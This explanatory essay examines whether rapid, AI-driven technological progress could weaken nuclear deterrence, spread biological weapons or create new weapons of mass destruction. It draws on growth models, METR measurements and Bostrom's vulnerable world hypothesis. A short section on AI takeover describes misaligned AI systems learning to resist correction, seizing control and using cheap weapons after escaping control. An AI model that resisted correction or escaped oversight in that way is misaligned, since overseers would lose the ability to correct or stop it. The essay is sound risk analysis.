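# Nuclear, Biological, Cyber and New Mass-Destruction Risks During an Intelligence Explosion

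## The argument that fast AI progress endangers world order

World order here means the deterrence, treaties, alliances, norms and channels of communication that limit war between states. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, partly because of these arrangements and partly because of luck. Some philosophers, AI researchers and scholars of international relations fear that artificial intelligence could overwhelm these arrangements. If machines come to do most of the world's research, they argue, new weapons and new imbalances of power could arrive faster than governments can deal with them. Other specialists, mostly in nuclear strategy and in the study of how economies adopt new technology, think this fear is exaggerated or focuses on the wrong weapons.

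### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses the term for anything from today's language models upward, so that his conclusions do not depend on which system arrives.

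Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Fearon objects that the usual formula, an intellect that vastly exceeds ours, is "more of a placeholder than a definition", and doubts that anyone can plan around it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help anyone judge what such a system could do to, say, a fleet of submarines, and much of the dispute over deterrence depends on that question.

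An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI that improves AI. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon outstrip us. The mathematician I. J. Good later gave a reason, which was that such a machine could redesign itself and the better version could do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a modern version in which 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year.

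A technology explosion is a large and sustained speed-up of technological progress caused by AI research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect mathematics, computer science and anything researchers can simulate to advance fastest, while drug trials and high-energy physics, which depend on slow or costly experiments, lag. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once AI and robots replace human labour. Factories would make robots that build more factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. In their view, the technology explosion alone would be enough to cause most of the dangers they discuss.

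### Weapons of mass destruction and nuclear deterrence

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a weapon that can kill very large numbers of people in one use or one campaign. The term traditionally covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons (the last spread radioactive material without a nuclear blast), though their effects differ enormously. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A single large nuclear warhead can ruin a city. Germs reproduce, so a small release can in principle become a pandemic. The Black Death, which arose naturally, killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. Because WMDs are defined by their effect, the category can also include weapons outside the traditional four. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that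 one lethal insect-sized drone for every person alive would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Cyberattacks are a borderline case, since most of the deaths would come indirectly, through the failure of power, water or hospitals.

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A first strike is a nuclear attack launched before the enemy fires. The most tempting kind is counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities, because complete success would leave the victim unable to fire back. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. States therefore spend heavily on protecting their nuclear forces. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers, Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani,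 a former White House technology official, explained in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that misses even one submarine therefore gains almost nothing. When each side can absorb the other's worst attack and still destroy it, the two are mutually vulnerable, and starting a nuclear war would be suicidal. Fearon, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, notes that nuclear weapons can destroy a population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it very hard to invade. The outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends less on which is stronger than on which will run the greater risk of escalation over the matter in dispute. Deterrence therefore makes deliberate conquest unlikely but never reduces the chance of nuclear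 war to zero.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI could compress decades of technical progress into a few years.
2. Societies and international institutions adapt more slowly than that.
3. The change shifts power between states quickly and unpredictably.
4. It weakens existing restraints on mass destruction, or makes the means available to more actors, or creates new means.
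5. So the yearly risk of catastrophe rises for as long as the transition lasts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the opening premise by comparing the growth of AI and human research labour. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is likely if nobody slows AI down. To illustrate this, they imagine the years 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

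The danger arises because technology accelerates while people still need time to learn, argue, vote and negotiate, and legislatures keep to their calendars. If everything sped up equally, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, the same events would simply happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technical change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Regulators already lag behind digital technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. A tenfold speed-up would make this lag far worse unless AI advisers sped up government too, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to happen only in part.

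The third premise concerns what governments fear as well as how strong they are. A government cannot count a rival's AI capabilities the way it can roughly count planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments may therefore each conclude that they would win a war. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side has already broken into its networks. And a government that expects its rival to pull far ahead may prefer to start a preventive war now, before the rival becomes stronger.

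The fourth premise holds if any one of three claims is true. AI might weaken an existing restraint, above all by making nuclear forces easy to find or missiles easy to shoot down. It might put biological or chemical weapons within reach of small groups. Or it might yield new weapons, such as "mirror" bacteria, built from reversed molecules that human immune defences may fail to recognise. A critic who shows that nuclear deterrence will hold therefore still has to answer the other two claims.

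Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because research also produces protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention germ-killing far-ultraviolet lamps, stockpiles of protective equipment and better tracking of new pathogens. The conclusion also requires that, for a while at least, dangerous inventions outpace protective ones or governments are slow to deploy the protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that the yearly risk would rise significantly for many years. But they do not claim that a fast century of progress is worse overall than a slow one, and a short period of high yearly risk can add up to less than a long period of moderate risk.

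### Destructive power and the chance of use

The argument is that fast AI progress could raise both the chance that somebody uses a weapon in a given year and the number of deaths if they do. Expected deaths that year are the product of the two. A state that builds ten times as many warheads raises the possible death toll. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that an industrial explosion could enlarge arsenals by orders of magnitude. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities makes harvests collapse, is unlikely with today's stockpiles but much more likely with arsenals that large. Their claim about today's stockpiles is contested.

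A missile shield can raise the chance of use without adding any warheads. A state behind an effective shield could attack without fear of retaliation, and a leading power that expected its rivals to build shields might feel pressed to strike while it still had the advantage. The spread of skills also raises the chance of use. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen in a given year if able to. If ten people are able to, the yearly chance of an attack is about one in 100,000. If a million are able to, and each decides independently, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Fearon, who doubts much else in the argument, thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

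The potential death toll of a war can affect how likely it is. Thermonuclear weapons enormously raised the possible death toll of a war between great powers, and on the usual account of deterrence, this is a large part of why no such war has happened. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls deterrence central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. But deterrence requires an identifiable attacker with something to lose, so it offers much less protection against an unknown group releasing a pathogen in an airport.

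### The separate worry about AI takeover

None of the steps above requires an AI system to disobey anyone, since obedient systems could still design weapons for a frightened government or a cult. Alongside rival states and rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues list the separate threat that AI systems whose goals differ from ours could learn to resist correction and take control. Rivalry can increase this risk, since officials who fear falling behind may tolerate a serious chance of losing control of their own systems. A system that escaped control could then use whatever bioweapons, drones or network intrusions the technology explosion had made cheap.

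### Who holds which view

MacAskill and Moorhouse, both of the Oxford research group Forethought, make the broadest case for danger. Besides weapons, their concerns include seizures of power by small groups and the treatment of digital minds, and the common problem is lack of time. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, concentrate on national security. They distinguish two kinds of "superweapon". One would let a state dominate while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a rival's infrastructure, and the other would overturn the nuclear balance altogether. They expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects that go too far. Rendall, a scholar of international relations, and his two philosopher co-authors warn in a paper made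 public in October 2026 that an American race to superintelligence could end in defeat, war or loss of control. They also doubt that China is currently running such a race.

The best-known objection to the idea of sudden change comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their joint work, separate invention (a new method, such as the language model) from innovation (a product, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion (people adopting the product and then adapting their work to it). According to a summary by Aalborg University, they expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep control. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence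 would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This objection is strong against forecasts of overnight economic upheaval but weaker against the weapons premise, because a hospital system must retrain thousands of people to benefit from a discovery, whereas a dangerous recipe has to reach only one capable group. Fearon would answer that weapons also need factories, production lines and trained users, and he is surely right about most military equipment.

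Fearon, like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, disputes the premise about restraints. All three think AI is very unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker would have to find all of the opponent's nuclear weapons at once, could never rehearse the operation, and would face decoys and other countermeasures. Fearon nonetheless accepts that AI will probably spread biological and chemical weapons to individuals and small groups, so he also supports part of the argument. Pimpale (2026) disagrees with them about nuclear weapons, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance.

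Countermeasures take time, so whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence depends partly on how fast it progresses. If progress is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a threatened state will have years to hide its missiles better. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a very fast take-off in AI could change their conclusion. Fearon concedes less, since he thinks even a state without AGI could fall back on cruder methods, such as smuggling warheads into enemy territory beforehand. Such methods might well preserve deterrence, but they would leave nuclear weapons hidden near foreign cities.

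## How fast AI could speed up technology

The time threatened states would have to protect their missiles depends on how quickly AI speeds up research. The claim that a century of progress could fit into a decade rests on two estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: how fast AI research labour could grow, and how much extra labour a tenfold speed-up would need. Some of the inputs are measurements and others are guesses, and the guesses affect the conclusion more than the growth rates do.

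### The growth of AI research labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse express AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. It is the product of three quantities. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to create a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability each unit of that calculation produces, so if efficiency triples, a third of the calculation produces an equally good model. Inference compute is the computing power available for running finished models, which limits how many copies can work at once. Better training also reduces the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability, so a company that improves its training tenfold can run about ten times as many equally good AI researchers, or a smaller number of smarter ones.

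In early 2025, training compute and algorithmic efficiency together were growing more than tenfold a year, and inference compute was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these rates meant that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. The two scenarios in the table describe the decade after parity, the point when AI systems collectively match the research effort of all human scientists.

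| | Early 2025 | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× a year | no growth | 2× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 5× a year |
| Inference compute | 2.5× a year | 2× a year | 2.5× a year |
| AI research effort | at least 25× a year | 5× a year | 25× a year |
| Increase over ten years | | about 10 million× | about 100 trillion× |

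Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort was growing 600 times faster, based on a 25-fold annual increase, or 2,400 per cent. This growth makes little difference to science while AI contributes little, but a great deal once AI research effort matches human effort, which they think is likely within two decades and possible within one. Their evidence is mostly trends in benchmark scores and computing power. They acknowledge that benchmarks consist of tidy, self-contained problems, whereas researchers have to choose their own questions and often wait days for results.

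### How much labour a century in a decade needs

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the rate of progress. People working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call stepping on toes. Easy discoveries also tend to come first, so each further advance takes more work, which they call fishing out. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard formula:

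growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. In the model, λ is 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times. β, the strength of fishing out, is 2.4. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues' study of economic growth since 1930. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

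For technology to grow ten times faster, starting immediately, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then rise by 40 per cent a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find. After ten years the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold. This is the source of the claim that a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times more research effort.

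The conservative scenario supplies ten million times more research effort. By the same formula, this would raise the level of technology about 50-fold in a decade, an advance that would take more than 300 years at the old pace. But Bloom and colleagues studied a period when research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the formula would hold if effort grew fivefold every year.

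The conservative scenario also makes one rather generous assumption, that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore help only in ever-larger training runs. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, research effort would triple annually and rise about 59,000-fold over the decade. If they didn't improve at all, extra chips alone would still increase it a thousandfold. Both figures exceed 620, so the scenario would still hold with slower algorithmic progress.

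### Whether thought can replace experiments

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought, but real research also needs laboratories, prototypes and time, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by rounding the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiplying by ten, which gives 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand, although the version with extra chips and no better algorithms does not. The factor of ten is an assumption, and it presumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments.

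A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether more thinking can make up for limited physical inputs. Suppose research output depends equally on thinking and on physical inputs such as experiments and equipment, and AI makes thinking a thousand times more plentiful while the physical inputs stay fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to model production, more of one input can always compensate for a shortage of another. Output would then grow by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32.

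Suppose that thinking and experiments are strong complements, as a recipe and its ingredients are. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, whose elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises output to 1 ÷ (0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or just under twice its original level. Even a billionfold increase would not quite double it. If physical inputs also rise tenfold, however, output rises about 20-fold. With strong complements, the speed of progress therefore depends on how quickly people or robots can build laboratories.

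MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a related worry, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, that AI researchers might finish all the work that can be done in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. They model this by replacing S^λ with a logarithm. Ten million times more effort then raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a 13-fold increase before allowing for fishing out. They acknowledge that a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear once fishing out is included.

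They nonetheless think it more likely than not, for several reasons. Abundant labour could design far more informative experiments and learn more from existing data. In biochemistry, materials science and robotics, simulations could often replace physical tests. A shortage of experiments would also give companies a strong reason to build more laboratories. These are good reasons to think the limit can move, but they don't show how far.

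They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. The arithmetic may be correct, but the century from 1925 to 2025 produced antibiotics, jet aircraft and atomic bombs. A decade of brilliant mathematics with little new hardware would resemble that century much less than the thought experiment suggests.

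### The software feedback loop

AI could also speed up its own improvement without any new chips. If AI systems find better algorithms, the same hardware can run more or better AI researchers, which then find even better algorithms. This software feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research input yields at least a doubling of output, through many doublings in a row. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but the next achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement and the one after that still less, progress speeds up briefly and then fades.

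By the formula above, technology rises in proportion to S^(λ/β) in the long run. With the economy-wide values, λ/β is about 0.31, so doubling research effort would raise technology by only about 24 per cent. The loop can sustain itself only if research is far more productive in software than in the economy as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be, since estimates in several areas of software suggest that doubling effort more than doubles efficiency. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Software also has plenty of room to improve, because by some measures language models use about 100,000 times more computation to learn than a human brain does.

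The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this kind of reasoning in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest criticisms of the idea. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among sceptics who argue that the case depends on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, or about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice. Solid evidence supports the objection about growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that new ideas have become harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress has required more and more researchers.

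Defenders reply that better AI can do more AI research, whereas better crops did not turn into more plant breeders. This difference is important, but fishing out still happens. Stagnation is just no longer the default, and the outcome depends on whether software returns exceed the threshold. The doubt about what intelligence would achieve in practice resembles the problem of experiments, which defenders cannot answer as quickly.

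In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that a rapid loop is possible but criticises the mathematics of its most dramatic version. Economists' models often treat improvement as continuous, and if the returns exceed the threshold, capability in these models reaches infinity by a finite date. In practice each turn of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI keeps doubling the speed of the computers it runs on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then half a year, and the speed would reach infinity after four years. This happens only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each turn always takes at least a month, for example, capability never reaches infinity, however large each improvement is.

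Feedback loops in AI development vary enormously in length. Replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades, improving the way a large model trains takes months, and rewriting the software around a model may take seconds. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Ord therefore expects progress to accelerate for a while, settle into a faster but steady rate of growth, and finally level off. This does not reassure him, because a process ten times faster than the human-only one would still deliver a decade of progress every year. The argument about weapons requires only a speedup of that size, so it could hold even if the singularity hypothesis is completely wrong. It could even hold without a feedback loop, as in the conservative scenario.

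### Measurements in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that this time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and extrapolated that within three to six years AI might automate many tasks that take human experts up to a month. Ord describes the growth in recent years as exponential, or perhaps faster. But METR's test suite contains no task longer than 16 hours of human work, and METR warns against using it to estimate anything beyond that, so it does not cover the month-long tasks in the forecast. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at routine professional computer work. The model might still lack creativity, or the ability to learn efficiently from few examples.

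Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that AI companies have published on their own research. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, made them about four times as productive. The amount of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

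These figures all point in the same direction but are hard to interpret. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so OpenAI's must have started below 1 per cent, and it shows how much the company uses AI rather than how much it discovers with it. Lines of code are a poor measure of ideas. People also misjudge their own productivity. In a METR study, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower, though the programmers believed they had worked faster. Today's tools are much better, but that mistake is a reason for caution about the fourfold figure.

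Cunningham, of METR, and his co-authors made the most careful attempt to find out whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. They say it does if the product of three numbers exceeds one. The first is the return to research, which is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. They set it at 1 because both were roughly tripling each year. The second is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They estimate that each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort. For the product to exceed one, this must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

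The fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic accompanied a rise of 16 points over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model from February 2025. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power, though they expect the effect to grow stronger.

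The conclusion is fragile. Their figure for the improvement of algorithms dates from 2024, and they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for the entire training process. Substituting that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean that the loop was already sustaining itself. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers points the other way. It found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Ord also shows mathematically that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will run away, or that it won't. He would treat such numbers as partial evidence and wants companies to report their generation times as well.

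The need to run experiments may slow AI research, as it does chemistry. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and about 10 per cent to final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing, which decided the outcome of the invented example above, but their results were inconclusive.

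Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow ones alone could accelerate AI research. Mathematics and software might then progress rapidly while messier work hardly changes.

Forecasts of the timing differ widely, partly because they concern different events. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of that point. Expected dates have moved much closer since the survey, according to Rendall and colleagues. In August 2025 METR asked about a narrower event, whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power and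 algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has a stake in the answer.

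### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and still expect inventions to spread slowly. Evidence from businesses so far supports this expectation. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

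This objection weakens the century-in-a-decade calculation more than its defenders usually acknowledge, because the formula measures technology by productivity across the whole economy, which rises only after firms put inventions to use. The claim that AI could *discover* a century's worth of technology in a decade is easier to defend, but the formula does not measure discoveries alone. Politics may slow progress further, since local opposition and other obstacles led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

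Fearon applies the same reasoning to armed forces, objecting that procurement and production take time. These delays could keep the military balance stable for years after a breakthrough, unless robots take over manufacturing as well. They offer much less protection against software weapons.

### Weapons research that needs few experiments

An uneven speed-up would reach some weapons long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in software, games and mathematics. Hacking tools fit that description best, because an attacker can test them on copies of the target's software thousands of times a day. Software for controlling drones fits almost as well, since engineers can train it largely in simulation, but the drones themselves still have to be built. Programs that search satellite images and sonar recordings for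 missiles and submarines also need little laboratory work, but they need examples of their targets, which rivals try to hide.

Biology comes somewhere in the middle. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in one year what MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken about 80 years by experiment. But a protein's shape is not enough to fully predict what it does in a living body, so anyone designing a pathogen would still need slow and uncertain tests. Missile defences and nuclear weapons depend most on the physical world. Warhead designers already rely heavily on computer models, and better models would not increase a state's supply of plutonium.

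## What makes a society or an international order fragile

Better hacking tools cause a disaster only if hospitals, power companies and governments fail to respond in time. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that societies and international institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes. Testing that claim requires a definition of fragility.

### What fragility means

A society or an international order is fragile to the degree that it loses its basic functions under a shock of a given size and speed. A hospital that can treat 100 casualties a day can treat 1,000 who arrive evenly over ten days, but if all 1,000 arrive on one morning, 900 are still waiting at the end of the day. A larger hospital could withstand the faster shock, so calling a hospital or a country fragile means little without specifying the shock's size and speed.

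Exposure is how often and how heavily shocks strike. A vulnerability is a weakness through which a shock does damage, such as a single pumping station that supplies a whole city. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. A remote island with one doctor and few visiting ships has little exposure to epidemics, but one infected sailor could start an outbreak that overwhelms it. AI could raise a country's exposure by enabling more people to attack it, even if its hospitals stayed the same. An international order is likewise fragile if a modest shock can stop it from limiting war between states.

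*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "resilience" in a slightly different sense, to mean a society's capacity to adapt. It describes a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, the capability spreads, a person uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Governments can still act at three points after a capability has spread. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute hackers. Defence makes attempts fail, as when companies find and repair flaws in their software. Remedy limits the damage from attempts that succeed, through backup power for hospitals or drills for restarting the electricity grid. All three take time. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies needed decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely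 understood.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether there could be a technology that no ordinary society would survive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far through luck rather than care, and a technology cannot be un-invented once it is discovered.

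His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

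- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are involved.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

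Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to build a bomb. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, students would have guessed the reason. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's metal and glass. Before long, extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

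Bostrom says a civilisation has a Type-1 vulnerability when a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, meaning the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A less deadly weapon has to be easier to make to have this effect. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

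In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. His example is the "safe first strike". If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, neither side could count on retaliating after an attack or firing when it saw one coming, and mutual fear could push two fairly ordinary governments into war. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. His example is "worse global warming", in which the same emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

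A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated scientists would not see coming. Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but experts sometimes make serious mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

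The hypothesis concerns the level of technology, not how fast it rises, so it could be true of a world that takes ten thousand years to reach the dangerous level. Speed matters because it affects how long a vulnerability lasts, from the discovery of an easily made weapon until protection becomes affordable. Faster research can shorten this period if protection depends mainly on invention, but it helps much less if protection also requires new laws, trained staff and construction.

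### Objections and the surveillance remedy

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it is a claim about all possible future technologies. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would prove that such devices are possible, but not that their discovery was nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly that no such capabilities are likely to arise, and criticizes many technologists for assuming this without argument.

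Nielsen illustrates how a danger could stay hidden by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin unreactive coating. Fire would be unknown there, but once chemists understood magnesium, a single spark with a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and an imagined planet is weak evidence about Earth. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

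The urn is also a poor picture of research, because scientists often have a good idea of what they are about to find. Bostrom suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours. Nielsen's more fundamental criticism implies that an invention has no fixed colour. Fire does far less damage in a city with fire brigades and fire-resistant buildings, and a pathogen's effects depend on how much immunity people already have. If so, whether a technology destroys civilisation depends partly on what else that civilisation has invented and built.

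Bostrom recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection ideally comes first. He concedes that this fails where attackers keep the advantage no matter how far technology advances. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. He also worries about relying on new technology to fix the dangers of old technology, because this shifts power towards whoever builds the new technology.

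If the world really is vulnerable, Bostrom thinks the general solution is extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He deliberately says almost nothing about the obvious objections, which he regards as well known.

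He also considers changing people's motives, but estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from easily made weapons, because nobody knows how deadly such a weapon would be. Suppose it might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to nearly everyone alive, a range of about four factors of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling in deadliness, which is about 0.3 of a factor of ten. The chance of devastation therefore falls by roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 percentage points.

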